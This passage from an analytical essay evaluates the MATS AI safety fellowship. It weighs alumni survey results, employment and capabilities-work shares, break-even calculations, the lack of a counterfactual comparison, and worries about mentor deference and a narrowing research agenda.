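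Then there is the value of having been at MATS at all. *Where do MATS alumni go*, an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, counts how often alumni named different ways in which MATS had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
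| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

Skills ranked first, but CVs, connections and references together received more than twice as many mentions as skills. If a better CV only moves someone ahead of an equally good candidate, it can speed up their career without adding to the research. It does more good if it helps employers find capable people they would otherwise have missed.

### Alumni whom MATS slowed down

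The 2024 survey also asked whether MATS had made any outcome worse. Many alumni said no. MATS published seven criticisms but did not say how many alumni had any.

Two of the seven thought they might have become better programmers or engineers without MATS, one of them by staying in a job with harder technical problems. Another resented losing research time to the research proposal and a five-minute talk. One had slightly strained relations with a PhD supervisor by leaving to do unrelated work. One alumnus would not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether that was a change for the better.

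One person who attended MATS in 2023 thought 2024 would have been better, because by then they had learned more machine learning on a separate course called ARENA. They worried that having already taken part would count against them if they reapplied. So although MATS aims to save time, someone can attend too early.

The most negative comment came from someone who left feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, which had slowed their interest and involvement. They did not blame MATS alone, and wondered whether the realisation might be for the better. People like this seem especially likely to ignore an alumni survey, so seven comments are a poor guide to how common such experiences are.

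### The newest figures

According to its website, MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, and 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS reported slightly higher shares earlier: 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, according to its call for the Winter 2026 cohort, and about 80% of alumni in general, according to its call for summer 2026.

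The fall from 80% to 75% may not mean that fellows are doing worse, because the older figure, at least in its first version, left out recent graduates, who have had less time to find work. MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at any of these percentages. In 2024 it said it was looking up where every alumnus worked, since this is usually public. If the percentages come from that search, they avoid most of the non-response problem and deserve more trust than the 2024 survey. It would also help to know whether MATS counts people in the extension, who can stay on its funding for up to a year.

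The 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go* breaks down the answers of 106 of them by cohort. About 64% had published something since MATS. The share was about 77% among those whose latest cohort was before summer 2025 and 36% among the rest, who had barely had time to publish.

The survey's employment figures are hard to use. In the newest group, 94% are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, but the accompanying summary says that between 50% and 80% or more work at safety organisations. In its wider analysis of selection, MATS advises treating the survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

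Even a perfect count of the alumni who work in the field wouldn't show how much MATS speeds people up, because we would also need to know when, or whether, they would have entered the field without it.

### The missing comparison

No published report compares MATS fellows with similar applicants whom MATS rejected, and other fellowships lack this evidence too. Chris Clay assembled a dataset of more than 600 people from nine fellowships. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, he calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and says several fellowship leaders want to know their programme's. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found MATS among the most transparent programmes it examined, but found nobody who had established a fellowship's counterfactual impact.

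MATS could start by using its existing records to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, looking up when each first got an alignment job or published a paper. MATS has found that applications barely predict performance, which suggests that the two groups were nearly equal to begin with. If the rejected applicants caught up after a year, MATS would mostly have given its fellows an earlier start. If a gap remained after five years, that would suggest MATS had changed people's careers or made them lastingly better at research.

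Suppose 75% of the fellows in this comparison were in the field after two years. MATS would account for about 10 percentage points of that if 65% of the near misses were in the field too, and about 50 if only 25% were. The current evidence is consistent with either case.

The comparison would reveal less about the best fellows, who are far above the cut-off and from whom MATS expects most of its impact. They might gain more from a good mentor than a borderline fellow does, or they might have succeeded anyway.

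Rejected applicants also have more alternatives than they once did, including other programmes that provide mentors. Kidd has argued for comparing MATS with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there, but that comparison now looks too favourable to MATS. The Astra Fellowship ran in Berkeley at the same time as MATS's Winter 2023-24 cohort, and one MATS fellow named it as the alternative, with a PhD as the next choice. For someone with an offer from Astra, the gain from MATS is only the difference between the two programmes.

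Other fellowships can also contribute to the careers of people who go through MATS. Naci Cankaya, now at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had mentors at both MATS and SPAR, another programme that pairs newcomers with researchers. Clay found that 21.5% of the people in the dataset had done at least one other fellowship. When someone has been through two programmes, both can count that person's career as a success, and neither can easily tell how much it contributed.

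If places are scarce, a fellow who chooses MATS over Astra frees a place at Astra for someone else. MATS may then have done little for that fellow but still have added a trained researcher to the field. One winter mentor reasoned this way, guessing that without their mentoring, two fewer people would have been in fellowships like these, though perhaps not the two they taught. But some mentors told Rocket and colleagues that they would have mentored for another programme if they had not been at MATS. In their case, MATS may have moved mentorship between programmes without adding to it.

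## Does sending more people through MATS help the field?

By 2023, critics were complaining that AI safety programmes were trying to grow the field too fast. They feared that there would be more aspiring researchers than jobs, that some trainees would end up making AI more powerful, and that newcomers would repeat their seniors' opinions without examining them. MATS responded that year. Others have since argued that MATS is now big enough to steer the field's research and is doing so badly.

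### Are there enough jobs?

The best part of MATS's answer in 2023 was that some alumni create jobs for others. Three had already started teams or organisations: Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, Leap Labs, and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MATS also expected more employers and funders to enter the field as interest in AI grew. It counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes too, if they did more alignment-relevant work or gained skills that might get them an alignment job later. The skills criterion is too easy to meet, since almost any technical job teaches such skills.

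The main case is Apollo, which one respondent to the 2024 alumni survey said "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". This is one person's guess, but if it's right, MATS deserves some credit for every job at Apollo, and that could matter more than many ordinary placements.

In the discussion under his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd estimated that about 10% of alumni had founded something. He did not claim credit for all of them, because he expected that most were already interested. He had done little beyond giving a short talk each programme and inviting would-be founders to chat. MATS has since gone further, and *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists a track for founders and field-builders in Winter 2027, on the grounds that "the bottleneck is increasingly organizational".

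Neel Nanda was wary of encouraging junior people to found organisations. He argued that founders constantly have to make hard judgements without a mentor to defer to, and often without clear feedback when they are wrong. He generally recommends founding an organisation only after some experience in the field, and thinks most attempts to start mechanistic interpretability organisations look doomed. Kidd replied that many small companies fail in a working startup scene. Even if Kidd is right, an organisation that fails within a year or two does little for the job market.

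Kidd's case for more founders rests on three growth rates. Mentor applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. Over three years at those rates, mentor applications would rise almost 11-fold and fellow applications almost 6-fold, while the number of working researchers would only double. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. That would take growth of 33% to 78% a year, whereas growth of 25% would make it only six times larger.

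Kidd concludes that the field is short of founders and training programmes, but we would expect the same figures if it were short of jobs. More training helps if employers can't find capable people, but if they can't afford to hire them, it adds to the number of people looking for work. The 2024 extension gave some evidence that people were waiting for jobs, since three of the 18 fellows who reported back were unemployed months later.

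Oliver Habryka disputed that growth depends on founders. He pointed out that large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind can absorb a great many people, though he thought sending them there would often have quite bad consequences. So there may be enough jobs, but many are at the companies building the most capable AI.

### Do fellows end up advancing capabilities?

In the 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents (one of 72) were working on AI capabilities. MATS had first published a figure of 7%, based on five people. It later removed two who had not finished the programme before Winter 2023-24, which put them outside the survey's scope, and two more who had answered late, in September 2024. Including those two late replies would give 4.1% (3 of 74), but MATS thought this would be misleading because it had excluded other late replies too. All of these figures are small, although alumni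 who had gone into capabilities research may have been less likely to respond.

In 2025, Kidd first wrote that 27% of alumni worked on safety at frontier labs. A commenter replied that in Kidd's position they would be "much more alarmed" by this than by the failures of an earlier recruitment effort. Kidd then corrected the claim, saying that 27% of the alumni who worked on AI safety did so at for-profit companies of any kind, not just frontier labs. Since 80% of alumni worked on AI safety, this was about 22% of all alumni (0.27 × 0.80). Kidd put the share working on capabilities at frontier labs at about 2%.

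The 27% figure was never a measure of capabilities research, but correcting it doesn't remove the worry. Habryka thinks that safety researchers at frontier labs have come under pressure to understate how dangerous AI is, and that this has set the field back. Another commenter asked why scarce charitable money should pay to recruit and train staff for extremely rich companies. Kidd believes that safety work at these companies does good on balance. Anyone who disagrees will count many of the 22% against MATS, whatever their job titles.

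MATS argued in 2023 that few of its fellows were new to AI. The median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly through AI safety channels. It also paid much less than an industry internship and asked applicants to engage with difficult safety questions, which it hoped would put off people who just wanted a career in AI.

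MATS then set an exchange rate. It judged one more median fellow working on safety to be worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things of little consequence and safety has more easy gains left. This makes it possible to work out how many fellows could go into capabilities before the programme did more harm than good. Suppose one safety researcher offsets *r* capabilities researchers, a share *p* of fellows go into capabilities, and the rest go into safety. The harm equals the benefit when

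p = r × (1 − p), which gives p = r ÷ (r + 1)

At MATS's rates, the programme would break even if 83% (for *r* = 5) to 91% (for *r* = 10) of fellows went into capabilities. A sceptic who gives alignment and capabilities researchers equal weight would put break-even at 50%. The reported share in capabilities is far lower, at 2%, and would be 24% even if it included all of the 22% at for-profit companies.

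The formula assumes that fellows would otherwise have worked on neither safety nor capabilities. If MATS drew a fellow into safety who would have gone into capabilities, it added a safety researcher and also removed a capabilities researcher. The reverse happened if MATS introduced a committed safety researcher to a company that later moved them into capabilities, and nobody has counted how many fellows are in either group.

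The formula is also based on median researchers, whereas MATS expects a handful of fellows to produce most of its benefit. The harm may be just as concentrated. One exceptional alumnus who found a much better way to train AI could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by a great many ordinary safety researchers, but would account for a percentage point or less in a survey.

### Is the ratio of researchers the right measure?

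A commenter in a 2026 debate about training programmes defended MATS with a hypothetical example. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio would be 10 to 1. If MATS then added 500 people to each side, the ratio would fall to 7 to 1 (10,500 to 1,500). The commenter called this an improvement, and thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of the programme's people would go into capabilities.

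But this conclusion depends mostly on the choice of measure. When capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers 10 to 1, the ratio improves as long as MATS adds fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Judging MATS by the ratio therefore amounts to setting *r* at 10, the top of MATS's own range, without arguing for that value.

The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is the right measure in a simple case. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers that takes 10 years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. With 10,500 capabilities researchers it takes about 9.5 years, but 1,500 safety researchers do about 14,300 researcher-years of work in that time. Safety is much better off in the second case, provided that its work can be divided among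 more people.

Some AI safety work probably can't be done in parallel. If one result has to come before the next, or a government needs several years to pass and enforce a law, extra researchers don't make up for losing half a year. MATS partly accepted this in 2023, saying that careful sequential research would make more sense if powerful AI were a long way off, and that its own aim was to get as much work done in parallel as was prudent. The case for MATS on this point is strongest for people who expect powerful AI soon.

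In the same 2026 debate, MATS replied that one safety researcher offsets closer to 100 capabilities researchers, though it allowed that 10 was not a crazy figure. It also reported that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. That would put about 11% of the two groups combined in capabilities, well above the 1.4% in the survey. But it is still far below 50%, the break-even point if each safety researcher offsets only one capabilities researcher, so MATS can make its case without assuming a higher ratio.

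### When recruitment backfires

The alarmed commenter was thinking of AIRCS, a series of workshops where they helped MIRI recruit between 2018 and 2020. Their most obvious success was a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, this person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there in 2025.

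The commenter called this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. They still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, and made no claim about MATS as a whole. They argued that a short conversation can change someone's career, but the recruiter knows little about that person's reasons and has almost no control over what they do next. The people who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about what would help.

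This applies less to MATS than to an introductory workshop. MATS mostly selects people who are already interested in AI risk, and mentors work with them for months. But mentors judge research, and some fellows apparently arrive without much concern about existential risk. Kidd also pointed out that people in AI safety did not yet shun OpenAI when AIRCS was running, and that some of the companies alumni join today may look just as bad in a few years.

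### Do fellows defer to their mentors?

Apprentices are supposed to absorb a good deal from their mentors. One alumnus told MATS that the most valuable part of the programme had been rapidly internalising experienced researchers' view of the world. But fellows may also absorb their mentors' mistakes, and because researchers in the field still disagree about the basic questions, it may be years before anyone notices.

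MATS's advice in 2023 was to "download but don't defer", meaning that fellows should learn how their mentor thinks without taking it to be true. It tried to encourage this in several ways:

- Fellows had to submit their research plan a month into the in-person phase.
- Fellows usually shared an office with others who had the same mentor, so MATS tried to mix the groups in housing and in discussions of an alignment course.
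- Visiting speakers held opposing views, and several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

The plan requires fellows to explain the reasoning behind a project, but they can just repeat their mentor's reasoning. The mixed groups seem to be a better safeguard, because a fellow has to defend the project to people whose mentors would reject it. But group discussions have been hard to sustain, even after MATS made the ones on AI strategy optional. Kidd said in 2025 that MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, generally with low engagement. A commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding. Kidd replied that most of the previous cohort had received it, so the pressure might not be that great.

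*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) made a more basic criticism of mentorship. It argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, meaning how to tell whether a theory explains anything and which experiments would test it. Universities expect students to pick this up from their supervisors by "osmosis". The letter argued that this method is doubtful even at universities, because it depends on how good the supervisor is, and worse at MATS, where fellows have months instead of years. It asked for seminars that teach research method and strategy directly, and reported finding only two in the previous cohort that touched on either, a debate about interpretability and a session on technical writing.

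MATS replied that it had also run workshops on research strategy, and that its support staff discussed strategy with fellows one-to-one. The author was pleased, said MATS already seemed to be doing most of what the letter asked for, and agreed that people who join a team with a clear agenda need such training less. But the criticism has held up fairly well. The letter proposed direct teaching, and fellows tended to skip the later strategy sessions that came closest to it.

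Rapid growth could make all this worse. Another commenter on Kidd's post argued that newcomers to a slowly growing field have time to absorb what others know before they pass it on. At Kidd's growth rate of 25% a year, ignoring departures, a fifth of researchers have arrived within the past year. At 78% a year, the rate needed for a hundredfold increase in eight years, 44% would have arrived within the past year, and many of them would be learning mainly from each other.

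### Does MATS narrow the field's research?

The Winter 2023-24 cohort alone was equal in number to about an eighth of the field's technical researchers. Rocket and colleagues reported that 52% of the cohort's presentations were about interpretability. This concentration fits poorly with SERI's original plan to back many agendas so that they would not all fail together. Interpretability projects vary widely, but most depend on researchers being able to understand a model's computations well enough to use what they learn.

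The balance has since also shifted towards empirical research. Kidd thought the share of strong conceptual thinkers had fallen, but that their number had generally risen as cohorts grew because MATS considers variety when it chooses mentors. He did not give a count. Theory still has its own track for Winter 2027.

A commenter named Jeremy said MATS had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors working on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, which Jeremy confirmed. Kidd considered their research important and the decision not to keep them difficult. MATS had consulted its selection committee, which included experts in their field, and considered feedback from former fellows. One of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a trainee researcher. Kidd had offered to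 help both mentors hire.

Jeremy later conceded that his comment was low-effort and did not argue its case, and he called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across. But he still rejected the appeal to a committee. He thinks most of the field has its priorities wrong, and that MATS is responsible for doing better than the field rather than reflecting its opinion.

MATS seems unlikely to satisfy him through its present method, because experts whom the field respects will tend to favour research that the field respects. Kidd admits that choosing the committee introduces some bias. Kidd's remedy is to include people with divergent views and accept some mentors for the sake of variety. Staff could instead rely on their own judgement, as Kidd did for the second cohort and later regretted. Habryka thinks they are poorly placed to do so, because almost none of them do the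 kind of research they are trying to cultivate.

Other programmes can partly make up for MATS's choices. Both of the dropped mentors had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another training programme for alignment researchers. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), describes each fellowship project as a bet by the field and sorts projects from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme. Garg is right to consider the fellowships together, since a neglected agenda needs only one of them to take it up. But if they all consult similar experts, more fellowships add less variety than one might expect.

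The programme's short length may also favour quick experiments over deeper research. One MATS mentor found most of the projects at a cohort's poster session rather "shallow". The mentor did not expect deep science in three months, but saw few projects heading in that direction. They had spent their own 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety and writing a few blog posts, and believed this had helped them think more deeply afterwards. Fellows have good reason not to do the same, because a finished experiment helps them get a job, while three months of thinking may leave them with nothing to show an employer.

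For their latest cohort, the mentor had chosen people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce something. An applicant with no technical background replied that they would have loved such a place, but had been unsure about applying at all because most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis. The extension gives fellows more time for deeper work, but they apply for it after only a few weeks of research, when a thinker is likely to have less to show than an experimenter.
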